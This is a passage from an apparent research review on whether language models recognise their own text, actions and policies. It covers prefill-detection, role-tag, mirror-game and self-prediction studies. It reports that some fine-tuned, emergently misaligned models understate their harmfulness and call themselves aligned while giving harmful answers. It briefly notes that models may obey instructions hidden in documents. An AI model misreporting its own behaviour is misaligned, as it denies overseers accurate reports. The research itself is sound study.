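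Claude could have reached this answer just by noticing that "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. To test this, Lindsey reran the conversation and added the activation pattern for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, before the forced reply. This time, Claude often said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason the word had come to mind. The sentence and the reply hadn't changed, so Claude must have been relying on its earlier activations.

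The controls resemble those of a good mark test. Adding the pattern for some other random word didn't have the same effect, so the disturbance alone wasn't responsible. Adding the pattern for "bread" after the forced reply didn't have that effect either, as you would expect if Claude was checking what it had been thinking before the reply. Claude could still copy out the sentence accurately, so the added pattern hadn't simply replaced what it read.

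The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 and weaker in Anthropic's other models. Lindsey used only one form of question and stresses that such abilities are unreliable. He suggests a fairly simple mechanism, in which one part of the network measures how well the reply matches the model's earlier prediction.

G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama could tell when someone else had written the start of its reply. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and started its reply with "Haggis is". When they then asked whether someone had prefilled its answer, Llama could often tell. Next, they replaced its stored activations for the request with those from a different request, "Describe haggis". This made Llama less likely to report a prefill in five subject areas where it had reliably detected one. The probability fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 in one area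 and below 0.01 in the others. When Llama had answered freely and picked some other food, the same replacement could make it report a prefill that wasn't there.

The replacement worked even after Llama had finished its answer, just before its verdict. It also worked when the researchers left out everything related to surprise and entropy. Llama therefore seems to respond to its own text in at least two separate ways: its confidence changes while it reads, and it makes a check when asked.

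However, this experiment doesn't clearly show that Llama was checking an intention. Replacing the activations for the request also changes how Llama interprets the request. An answer about haggis fits a request to describe haggis, and any reader could see that without having written the answer. Lindsey's experiment with Claude is better evidence because the added pattern left the sentence readable.

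With more natural prefills, models use a mixture of cues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text as inserted.

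Models also sometimes returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion, or identified it and went along with it anyway. The two reactions were almost uncorrelated across models. Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to call it foreign but hardly changed how often they returned to their usual answer, which depended mainly on whether the insertion argued against their preference. A model that drops an inserted opinion may therefore just be restating its own view, without having noticed the tampering.

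Wang and colleagues also tested longer records of models fixing software, where some of the cues had nothing to do with style or intention. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a successful attempt as their own than a failed one. In one batch, the testing software had accidentally put hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to think it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags changed its answers considerably. Such tags give the subject a way to pass that the experimenter never intended, as a sticker does in a mirror test when it tugs at a bird's feathers.

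### Role tags

In an ordinary conversation, the easiest cue is the role tag. Li and colleagues gave the same message an assistant, user or system tag, and also analyzed what happened inside each model in three steps.

The first is to check whether the model represents an assistant message differently from the other two. At each layer of the network, the researchers measured the distances between the activations for the three versions of a message. They then calculated

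*R* = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from each, *R* is 2/10, or 0.2. A low value means the assistant version stands apart. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the user version and the system version. A layer passed if the assistant's ratio was the lowest of the three for at least 80% of 75 test messages. If any layer after the first third of the network passed, they said the model had a "self-index". Thirteen of the 25 models had one.

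Thirteen models had a self-index, including all seven that recognized the assistant message as their own. If the two properties were unrelated, this overlap would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The other six models didn't use their self-index to answer who wrote the message, so having one isn't enough for a model to recognize its own message.

Li and colleagues counted a model as having recognized its messages if it said "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others. "Recognized" is a generous word for some of these results, since EXAONE-4.0.1-32B qualified although it said "you" for only about a quarter of its assistant messages.

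The third step tests whether the self-index causes the answer. The researchers found the eight directions at each layer along which the assistant and user versions differed most. They then gave the assistant message the user message's values along those directions and changed nothing else. They tested six models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and in all seven cases the rate at which the model claimed the message as its own fell to 7% or less. The opposite edit made the models claim user messages more often, closing 9% of the gap between the two kinds of message in GLM-5.3-Flash and more than 100% in two other models.

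After the edits, the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two-digit numbers at least 93% of the time, so the edits had not made them generally confused. Changing eight random directions had much less effect on their claims.

The edits also affected how models played a game that didn't ask about authorship. In the game, the writer of a message says they have thought of a secret number. The model should wait for the user to guess if the message has an assistant tag, and guess if it has a user tag. Editing the assistant message to resemble a user message made gpt-oss-120b switch from always waiting to always guessing. The same edit had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B when it answered without reasoning, although the opposite edit had some effect. The self-index therefore influences more than one kind of behavior, but some models must have other ways to track who wrote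 each message.

Formatting also mattered. Qwen3.8-27B's software normally adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When the researchers left this block out and had the model answer without reasoning, the probability that it claimed the message fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the self-index disappeared from all but 9 of its 64 layers. When the model could reason first, it still claimed 63% of the messages. So in the simplest version of the test, this model relied mostly on the empty block and much less on the word "assistant".

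These results concern the source that the conversation *assigns* to a message, not its actual author. The models had not written any of the 150 short, neutral descriptions used as test messages, so a model that correctly denied writing them would have failed. Tracking assigned sources is still useful, because a model that loses track of them may obey instructions hidden in a document as if its user had given them.

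Li and colleagues compare the self-index to corollary discharge, a signal in animals. When a cricket sings, its brain sends a copy of the command to its hearing system, which then responds less to the song. The comparison is imperfect because the cricket's signal comes from the act of singing, whereas a role tag comes from software that can attach it to anyone's words. Claude's check against its earlier activations is a better parallel, since those activations come from the process that would normally have produced the reply.

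### Do any of these cues need a self-concept?

Each cue a language model could use to recognize its own text depends on a regularity the model can learn, as body-contingency learning does in animals, and each can fail in a different way.

| Cue | What the subject learns | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in a mirror | The image moves when the body does | A puppet wired to the body |
| Surprise or entropy | Which words usually come next | Text more predictable than its own |
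| Style | What its answers usually sound like | A good imitator |
| Earlier intention | Its replies usually match its predictions | An intention someone else has planted |
| Role tag | Messages with an assistant tag count as its own | A message with a false tag |

Of these cues, the check against an earlier intention is the most similar to body-contingency learning. The robot that recognized its reflection compared its motor commands with what it saw, and Claude apparently compared its predictions with what appeared in its reply. Both had information about their own activity that an outside observer lacks. A model has this information only during the current conversation, so the cue can't explain how it recognizes a page of its own text in a new conversation.

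A model that recognizes its own text by style, surprise or entropy does not compare an action with its result. It is more like a gartersnake that notices a change in a familiar scent. Role tags differ from these cues because the model learns a convention that its developers could have set up another way.

An ordinary program with no self-concept could use any of these cues. It could store samples of a model's style, log the model's predictions or read the role tags, and then print "mine" when it found a match. Language models may be doing more than this, but a correct answer doesn't show that they are.

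The best candidate for something more than cues in the text is a direction that Ackerman and Panickssery found in Llama's activations. It is associated with words such as "I" and "my". Pushing the model along it changed Llama's claims about authorship, and could also make Llama say it was something it wasn't or affect whether it mentioned itself when asked for an example of an AI assistant. So Llama seems to have a general representation of "me" that it can apply to a text.

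A model must also be able to add new information about itself to its self-concept. Researchers could test this by telling Llama an unfamiliar fact about its writing, such as that it never uses semicolons, without mentioning authorship tests. If Llama then used that fact to deny having written a text full of semicolons, and the effect depended on this direction, the direction would look more like part of a self-concept. If Llama denied writing the text just as often after hearing the same fact about another model, it would probably have learned only to reject texts with semicolons.

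## Can a model identify itself through its own actions?

An animal at a mirror can produce new evidence by moving and watching whether the reflection moves with it, which is called contingency testing. A model reading a finished text can only judge what is already there.

This matters most when the foil closely resembles the model. If the foil writes in exactly the model's usual style, reading more of the two texts will never help, because each word is equally likely to have come from either author. But suppose the model can add to its own text, and that half the time it would try to stand out by writing a word the foil writes only once in 1,000 words. When such a word appears in one of the texts, it favors that text being the model's own by 500 to 1. To use this evidence, the model has to know that it would have tried to stand out.

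In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues take up a proposal that a minimal self is a representation of one's body at a particular place and time, marked as the thing that is acting. They made simple video games in which several figures could be the player. People had to work out which one they were, and did so almost as well as possible. Other researchers have given AI systems similar problems, one in words and another with a simulated mirror.

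### The Mirror-Window Game

The 2026 online post *A mirror test for LLMs* describes a game in which a language model has to work out which of two streams of words is its own. The post refers to an earlier test by the same team, which appears to be the one in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) by Christopher Ackerman, so Ackerman, who also studied whether Llama recognizes its own text, probably co-wrote the post.

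A game has up to 20 rounds:

1. The model writes a single word or symbol.
2. The software shows it this word next to one from a foil, labeled "Source 1" and "Source 2". It decides at random which source is the model and keeps the labels fixed for the whole game.
3. The model either writes "1" or "2", which counts as its only guess, or writes something else and plays another round. It has to guess by round 20.

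The software puts both words under the same assistant tag, so the model can't use the tag to find its own. This precaution is necessary because some models rely heavily on the tag. The eight models without a self-index that Li and colleagues tested this way identified at most 8% of their own messages as their own, even with reasoning.

The software also deletes the model's reasoning after each round, so the model has to work out from the two streams which words it would have written. If the reasoning were kept, the model could win at once by choosing the source that shows the word it had just decided to write.

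A model has two good ways to identify itself through its own actions. It can mark itself by writing something so odd that only a player trying to be recognized would write it, or it can spell out a message to itself. In this invented example, the model is Source 2.

| Round | Source 1 | Source 2, if it marks itself | Source 2, if it sends a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meadow | xk-xk-88 | This |
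| 2 | Lantern | xk-xk-88 | is |
| 3 | Harbor | xk-xk-88 | me |

The model won't remember writing "xk-xk-88". But it can reason that a player in its position would want to stand out, and that Source 2 is clearly trying to.

### From easy foils to copies

The researchers made the foil progressively harder to distinguish from the player. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.6 did when it could reason before each move.

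| Foil | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Words that various models wrote when asked for any word | Nearly perfect |
| Words that Opus itself wrote when asked for any word | Still strong |
| Words from Opus's earlier games, in random order | Still strong |
| A live model imitating the player's style | Still strong |
| The player's own words, except for the last one to three | Chance |
| Another copy of Opus playing the game | Chance |

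Against the first foil, newer models generally did better than older ones, reasoning helped, and Anthropic's models did best. OpenAI's models dropped to chance when the foil used words that the models themselves had written.

Opus won mainly by reading the streams carefully. It tends to write ornate words such as "Kaleidoscope" and "Luminescence", and did so even more than usual in the game. In one game it chose the stream with longer, more elaborate words because they seemed typical of its own writing. When the foil used words from Opus's earlier games, Opus detected that one stream had a theme and the other jumped around. Without reasoning it couldn't do this, and its performance collapsed. When a live model imitated Opus, Opus identified that the imitation stuck too closely to one theme.

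The lagged foil removed most of these clues. The published games show that in each round, the software replaced the foil's older words with the player's own, leaving only the last few words from a live model. An odd word the player wrote in round 2 would appear in both streams by round 6. A marker could still work if the model recognized it within a round or so, but a message spread over many rounds would mostly appear in both streams.

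The live copy is harder still. The post calls this foil extremely challenging but not impossible, since random sampling makes the two copies write different words. But if both copies see the same streams with the same labels, then no player can beat it. Call the words in the two streams *a* and *b*, and everything the copies have seen before round *t* *h*ₜ. If the player wrote the first stream, the probability of the whole record is

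π(*a*₁ | *h*₁) × π(*b*₁ | *h*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *h*₂) × π(*b*₂ | *h*₂) × …

The record would be equally probable if the player wrote the second stream, because both copies follow the same policy π. It therefore provides no evidence about which stream is the player's, and a player with no memory of its own choices can't identify its stream with better than 50% accuracy. A chimpanzee facing an identical twin would not have this problem, because it can feel its own arm move.

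Opus also fell to chance in another version with a live foil, when the researchers told it that the foil was a copy of itself. A marker could still have worked. The drop suggests that Opus had been relying on its style and had no other method once it thought the other player shared it.

### Markers that the model ignored

The researchers counted words that looked like arbitrary markers to see whether any model was marking itself. Opus wrote such words in fewer than 10% of games. They seemed to become more common and more useful against the harder foils, but each condition had only 4 to 19 of them, so this could easily be chance.

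In one game against a lagged foil, Opus wrote "Testing" and "Mirror", then correctly reasoned that only a player who knew about the game would write them. In another, it tried to write something very unusual and wrote "Quizzaciously". One round later, it attributed that word to the foil and chose the stream with "Petrichor" instead.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used likely markers, such as "zyzzyva", "zxqv9" and a picture of a mirror, in over 70% of its games. Its reasoning often included a plan to choose a word it could recognize later. But it did no better than chance at identifying itself, whether or not it had used a marker.

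In one game GPT-5.4 wrote "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", while the foil wrote "Serendipity", "Aurora" and "Zenith". GPT-5.4 chose the foil as itself, reasoning that without any guidance it would probably write something like "Nebula" or "Aurora". That fairly describes its usual habits, since OpenAI's models favor words about the sky and minerals when asked for any word. But GPT-5.4 seems not to have accounted for the game giving it a reason to write differently.

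No model tried to send itself a message in any of the hundreds of games that the researchers read.

### A missing self-model or a missed strategy?

The post concludes that even the best models fail the test. On this view, a player needs to work out what it will know in the next round and what it would have wanted in the last one, and current models do this badly.

GPT-5.4's results fit this explanation, because it could write a marker but could not use one. Opus's results are less clear. It rarely marked itself, perhaps because its style had been enough to win against the easier foils. A model that doesn't mark itself for this reason is like a child in the mirror test who doesn't touch the rouge on her face because she sees no reason to.

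The post supports its conclusion with Ackerman's earlier test, which also found a weakness in how models represent themselves. In that test, people move objects between containers while others enter and leave the room, and the model has to say what is in one of the containers. The model can give up half a point to ask a teammate. It should do this if it left the room early, because its information may be out of date, but not if it stayed. When models had to act without written reasoning, none of the 28 did much better than chance at deciding when to ask, although the newest were as good as people at judging what a teammate knew.

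The post says this weakness is not going away as models improve, but that is true only of models that act without reasoning. When Ackerman let models reason in writing, several recent ones recognized their own ignorance as well as people did, and stronger models generally did better. In the Mirror-Window Game, Opus and GPT-5.4 failed even with reasoning, so the two failures may have different causes.

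A model can also have information about itself and not act on it. MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B were among the models that recognized their own messages when Li and colleagues asked who wrote them. But in the secret-number game, each took the same role whether the message was its own or the user's.

Two further experiments would help show whether GPT-5.4 lacks a self-model or just didn't think of marking its own stream. Researchers could show it the record of someone else's game and ask which stream came from a player trying to recognize itself. If GPT-5.4 answered correctly, it would understand markers in general and fail only to apply the idea to itself. Researchers could also explain marking to the model before the game, much as Asendorpf's team had children clean a doll's face before the mark test. A model that still lost to the lagged foil would have some problem other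 than not thinking of the strategy.

The post also holds models to a stricter standard than researchers apply to animals. It treats marking and message passing as better evidence of self-awareness than winning. But a chimpanzee passes the mark test if it touches the dye on its brow, regardless of how it worked out whose face it was seeing, and it doesn't have to leave itself a message. The chimpanzee can also feel and remember its own movements, while the model starts each round with only two lists of words.

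It is fairer to require a model to beat the difficult foils. A model with a distinctive style can pass without noticing any effect of its own choices, just as an animal can pass without using the mirror if the mark itches. A good test has to remove that cue. But a model that consistently beat the lagged foil should count as having passed, whatever method it used.

### Questioning a live copy

A model can also act by asking questions. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had a judge model question an unknown partner and decide whether it was another copy of itself. The partner was either a copy or a different model told to imitate the judge. The judge therefore has to recognize its copy in this test, whereas in the Mirror-Window Game the copy was one of the foils.

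The table shows how often each judge accepted its partner as a copy.

| Judge | Real copy | Opus 4.6 as impostor | GPT-5.4 as impostor | Gemini 3.1 Pro as impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | – | 40 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | 1 of 40 | – | 2 of 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 28 of 40 | – |

Opus accepted nearly all of its own copies, but it also accepted GPT-5.4 every time, so it could not tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all impostors, but also most of its own copies. With copies and impostors weighted equally, Opus scored 49% against GPT-5.4 and 76% against Gemini, while GPT-5.4 scored 56% to 58% against its two impostors.

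Opus also relied heavily on style and questions about identity here. When the researchers told it to ignore both and ask about substance instead, it caught Gemini in only 1 of 25 games, down from 22 of 40. It also caught Qwen3 32B, a weaker impostor, in 7 of 25 games instead of 24. Encouraging it to ask harder questions restored some accuracy. It still accepted every real copy, so losing those cues mostly made it more willing to say yes.

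Some evidence suggests that interacting helps. In a smaller experiment with a fixed number of questions, Opus caught Gemini 40% of the time after one question and 90% of the time after three or more. However, it caught Gemini only 55% of the time in the main experiment, where it could ask up to 40 questions, so the 90% may be partly luck.

### An agent in front of a simulated mirror

The MIRROR benchmark, which Ziliotto and colleagues released in May 2026, tested eight vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Each model controlled a humanoid robot in a simulated room with a mirror. The model could see through the robot's eyes but couldn't directly see the color of its own body. It had up to 100 steps to find its color in the mirror and walk to the matching cube. With three cubes, guessing would succeed a third of the time.

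The models were not built for this task, but the instructions gave them a large hint by telling them to identify their body color "using mirror evidence". They didn't have to discover, as Gallup's chimpanzees did, that a reflection could show them their own body.

There were five conditions:

1. The room has a mirror, which nothing labels as one.
2. The room has no mirror, but the instructions are the same.
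3. The room has a mirror, but the system message falsely tells the model that its robot is another color.
4. The room has a mirror and one to six other moving robots, some of which may be the same color.
5. The room has mirrors, moving robots and clutter that partly blocks the reflections. There is no matching cube to find, and the model just explores and reports its color.

The table shows how often each model succeeded, out of 21 attempts per condition.

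| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False text | Other robots | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 52% | 14% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 43% | 67% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 57% | 10% | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 5% | 33% | 38% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 19% | 52% | 38% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 38% | 71% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 10% | 33% | 38% | 19% |
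| Ministral 3 14B | 10% | 0% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

Across all eight models, success fell from 53% with the mirror to 18% without it, so most models that found the right cube probably used the reflection. The 18% is below the one-third expected from guessing because a model that never chose a cube counted as failing. Refusing to choose is sensible without a mirror, so a low score there is a good sign.

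Gemma 4 26B saw the mirror in every attempt but succeeded in only 57%, mainly because it often ran out of steps. It named its correct color at some point in 90% of attempts, and when it chose a cube, it was right 12 times out of 15. Ziliotto and colleagues instead interpret its success rate as a failure to extract and use information from the reflection. Ministral also named its correct color in two-thirds of attempts but chose a cube in only three, so its 10% success rate is weak evidence that it couldn't recognize its reflection.

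### Claims before the mirror

Sonnet 4.6 had the best results with the mirror, but in 62% of attempts it named a color as its own before the mirror came into view. Ziliotto and colleagues count this as confabulation, meaning a claim made without evidence.

However, most of the early claims were correct. Sonnet made an early claim in 13 of the 21 attempts. It never saw the mirror in one attempt, and it made a wrong claim before seeing the mirror in three, so at least nine of the 13 early claims named the right color. Guessing among the colors of the three cubes would do this well less than 0.5% of the time. Perhaps something other than the mirror revealed the color, or the software recorded the mirror as visible only after Sonnet had seen part of the reflection.

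The condition without a mirror raises a similar doubt. Sonnet claimed a color in every attempt and chose the right cube in 52% of them. Guessing would do at least this well about 6% of the time, so Sonnet may have been lucky, but it may also have had a hidden clue to the color. If there was a clue, some of Sonnet's successes with the mirror may not have depended on the mirror either. The experimenters could check by changing only the color of the reflection. A model that uses the mirror should then choose the cube that matches the reflection.

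### False text, other robots and clutter

False text about Sonnet's color reduced its success rate from 90% to 14%, although it saw the mirror in every attempt. In eight attempts, Sonnet named a wrong color before seeing the mirror, and it corrected itself in only one of them. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 52% of attempts with or without the false text.

Ziliotto and colleagues treat this as a test of whether a model relies on what it sees over a false belief about itself. But a model that has been told it is red and then sees a green robot could reasonably conclude that it is seeing a different robot. Developers also train chat models to follow the system message, so Sonnet may have treated "you are a red robot" as an instruction. Its failure shows that a sentence can override the reflection, but not that Sonnet can't use a reflection to learn about its body.

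The condition with other robots comes closest to contingency testing, because the model should be able to find its own reflection by moving and seeing which robot moves with it. Sonnet and Qwen 3.6 Plus both succeeded in 67% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 71%, compared with 43% when it was alone. It's hard to see why extra robots would help, and with 21 attempts per condition, the difference could be chance.

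A model could have succeeded in this condition without using its own movements. It saw only one image at a time and a short written record of what it had just done, so it could compare movements only through its own descriptions. It might instead have noticed that one of the reflected robots stood where its own viewpoint was. To test this, the experimenters could delay the reflections by a few steps or have another robot copy the model's movements, as the lagged foil copied the player's words.

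Success fell to 17% overall in the cluttered room, and Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that self-identification breaks down when the reflection is partly hidden. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told the model to explore the room and observe the other robots, but didn't make finding its own color part of the task. The model only had to fill in an "identification" field at each step, and it often answered "unknown". Sonnet's 48% is quite good, since a random choice among the ten possible colors would be right 10% of the time.

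As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from either test on newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. The MIRROR benchmark would be fairly easy to repeat, ideally with instructions that don't mention a mirror. The Mirror-Window Game is harder to repeat fairly, because the post explains both winning strategies and newer models may have been trained on it. A fair retest would need a different game that poses the same problem.

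## Is recognizing one's outputs the same as knowing one's policy?

In one round of the Mirror-Window Game, GPT-5.4 described its usual choice of words fairly accurately and still picked the wrong stream. It knew roughly how it tends to write, but not which writer it was. People use "self-recognition" for at least three abilities:

1. Output recognition is telling that a particular text or action came from one's own policy.
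2. Self-prediction is saying what one's policy would produce in a new situation.
3. Self-identification is knowing that the agent whose outputs one recognizes, or whose behavior one predicts, is oneself.

Suppose a burglar loses her memory and takes a job with the police. By studying the files on burglaries she committed, she learns to recognize the culprit's work and to predict how the culprit would get into any given house. She now has the first two abilities, and the policy she has learned is her own. But until she realizes that she is the burglar, she lacks the third ability and has no reason to fear arrest.

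### A predictor learns a policy, not its owner

An AI system can easily end up in the burglar's position. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against a copy of itself. Suppose the program includes a predictor that learns to forecast the opponent's moves. If the opponent's policy is *p* and the predictor's forecasts are *q*, the predictor's average log loss is H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*). Training can't change the entropy H(*p*), which depends only on the opponent, so it can only reduce the divergence D(*p* ‖ *q*), which reaches zero when *q* equals *p*. Because the opponent is a copy, the predictor then matches the program's own policy, even though no term in the formula represents whose policy it is.

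If a program cooperates 80% of the time in a game where the only other action is to defect, a predictor's average loss is 0.69 nats when it forecasts cooperation with a probability of 50%, 0.59 at 60%, 0.50 at 80% and 0.54 at 90%. Training therefore pushes the predictor toward 80%, whether the moves come from the program itself or from a stranger who also cooperates 80% of the time. A particular sequence of eight cooperations and two defections has a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.7%, either way, so the sequence is no evidence about which of them played it.

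To find out, the program would need contingency testing, which means checking a record of moves against its own decisions. If it has stored five decisions in a row to defect, its own record must show five defections. Another player's record would show the same five by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. Changing the program's parameters wouldn't help if the copy shares them, because both players would change together.

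When a language model is trained on its own text, *q* starts equal to *p*, so the divergence is already zero and on average the training changes nothing. If developers keep only the outputs that people rated highly, the model will shift toward those, but it would shift in the same way if an identical copy had written them. Accurate prediction therefore isn't evidence that a model has recognized a policy as its own, though it might work that out in other ways, for instance from what it has read about how developers train chatbots.

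### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known evidence for self-prediction comes from *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about small properties of answers they hadn't given. In a typical question, the model had to predict the second character of its response if it were asked to continue a list of animals. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

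Models were poor at predicting their own behavior until the researchers trained them on 30,000 examples of it. This training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task from 33% to 49%. To check whether a model was using more than the examples, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%.

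Llama also estimated fairly well how likely its different answers were, although its training examples contained only the most likely one. On the animal lists, its estimated probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for the outside model. After the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, its predictions matched its new behavior 35% of the time and its old behavior 22% of the time.

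Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict anything about long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Self-simulation gives a model information that an outsider lacks, but it doesn't require self-identification. The model only has to run its policy, which it does whenever it answers anything. The wording of the questions doesn't identify the model either, because the researchers also addressed the outside model as "you". GPT-4o therefore learned to answer questions about what "you" would say with facts about Llama. The training also didn't improve the models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves.

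### Describing a tendency acquired in training

Betley and colleagues (2025) reported in *Tell me about yourself* that models can describe tendencies they acquired in training, even when the training examples only demonstrated those tendencies. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments on open-weight models. They trained one model to choose a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, then asked it whether it prefers risk or safety. It described the trained tendency in 100% of its answers. A second model, trained to write insecure code, described that tendency in 82% of its answers when asked how secure its code is. A third, trained to get users to say a secret word, did so in about 70% of its answers when asked which word it wanted to hear.

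The cause may be quite simple, since Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results by adding a single fixed direction to an untrained model's activations. A direction that favors risk could make a model both choose gambles and say "risk", without the model using any knowledge of its choices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey describes a similar case. If someone stimulates the neurons that make a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because that word has become likely. He doesn't count this as introspection, because the model didn't register its own state before it answered.

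The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list are all about the model itself. A useful control would be to ask the risk-trained model whether *other* AI systems prefer risk. If its answers about them changed as much as its answers about itself, the training would have made risk more prominent in general, without teaching the model anything about itself.

Similar experiments have tested whether models can report when training has made them harmful. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them harmful in general, then retrained them on correct material. Across 15 models, the correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79. But the retrained trivia models understated their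 harmfulness. Retraining reduced their self-ratings from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that a model's description of itself can contradict its behavior. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice nearly always said they resembled a misaligned AI system more than an aligned one. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always said they resembled the aligned one more. Yet when asked each test question ten times, these versions gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

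The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% when it was harmful. Its preference for harmless answers may have been partly right, because it could have reached the 65% figure while answering harmfully only one time in ten. But the security and legal models were about as harmful as the three that called themselves misaligned, so the rarity of harmful answers can't explain the difference between the two groups. These models seem to pick the answer that fits their description of themselves, whether or not it reflects their policy.

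### Self-descriptions against an outside view

A model that describes itself correctly may just be describing AI assistants in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this on nine evaluations and twelve models, counting three frontier models twice because they were run with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then insists on a different option. The researchers measured how often the model gave in on each school or university subject, and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, so a model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often.

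| Information given | Who predicts, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
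| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| None | Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Asking about "you" mainly made the predictions more favorable. Models given only a description estimated their own rate of harmful behavior at 15 percentage points below a generic agent's.

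Two of these comparisons make self-knowledge look worse than it may be. An average of several models' answers is usually more accurate than a single answer because their errors partly cancel. A model that gives the same prediction for every situation scores zero, so the 0.04 reflects blanket denials as well as inaccurate predictions. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to the user on any subject. When the researchers asked which of two situations was more likely to make a model misbehave, the correlation rose to 0.22.

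A fairer comparison is between each model's answers and the behavior of individual models. When models were given the exact questions, their answers about themselves had an average correlation of 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. The models often did have distinctive behavior that they could have known about. On factual questions, nearly all the reliable variation was common to all the models, but on some of the agent tasks, most of it was specific to one model.

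In a further analysis, Blandfort and Pawar asked six models to predict one another's scores on factual questions, naming the model each time. The predictions correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own scores (0.28) than with the other model's scores (0.21). Apparently the predicting model worked through the questions itself and reported the result as a forecast about the other model. That would be self-prediction without self-identification, although the difference is small and a related effect disappeared on held-out data.

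### Do the baselines explain the conflict?

*Looking Inward* and *Strangers to Themselves* disagree mostly because they had models predict different things. *Looking Inward* tests whether a model can predict its answer to a single prompt, while *Strangers to Themselves* tests whether it can predict how often it does something across many prompts. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict their answers to single prompts, and this worked as it had in *Looking Inward*, raising Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 46% to 74%. But the correlation between that model's self-reports and its behavior across situations only rose from 0.18 to 0.19.

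They suggest that a model can learn to report its next answer because it already computes that answer, whereas how often it gives in to users is a property of the whole policy that no single computation contains. This explanation is plausible but untested.

The choice of baseline can't explain the advantage on single answers, because the outside model in that test had been trained on thousands of examples of the target's behavior. But the advantage disappeared when Binder and colleagues tested something closer to the second study: predicting whether a model would change its answer under pressure from a hint or a follow-up question. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

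*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of baseline on a broader task, predicting whether a given edit to a prompt, such as renaming a variable in some code, would change a model's response. After training on about 24,000 examples each, neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama 3.1 8B predicted changes in its own responses better than the other model did. Yet Belinda Li and co-workers had found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models when the edit only removed a hint about the answer. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may need more training to appear on a broader task.

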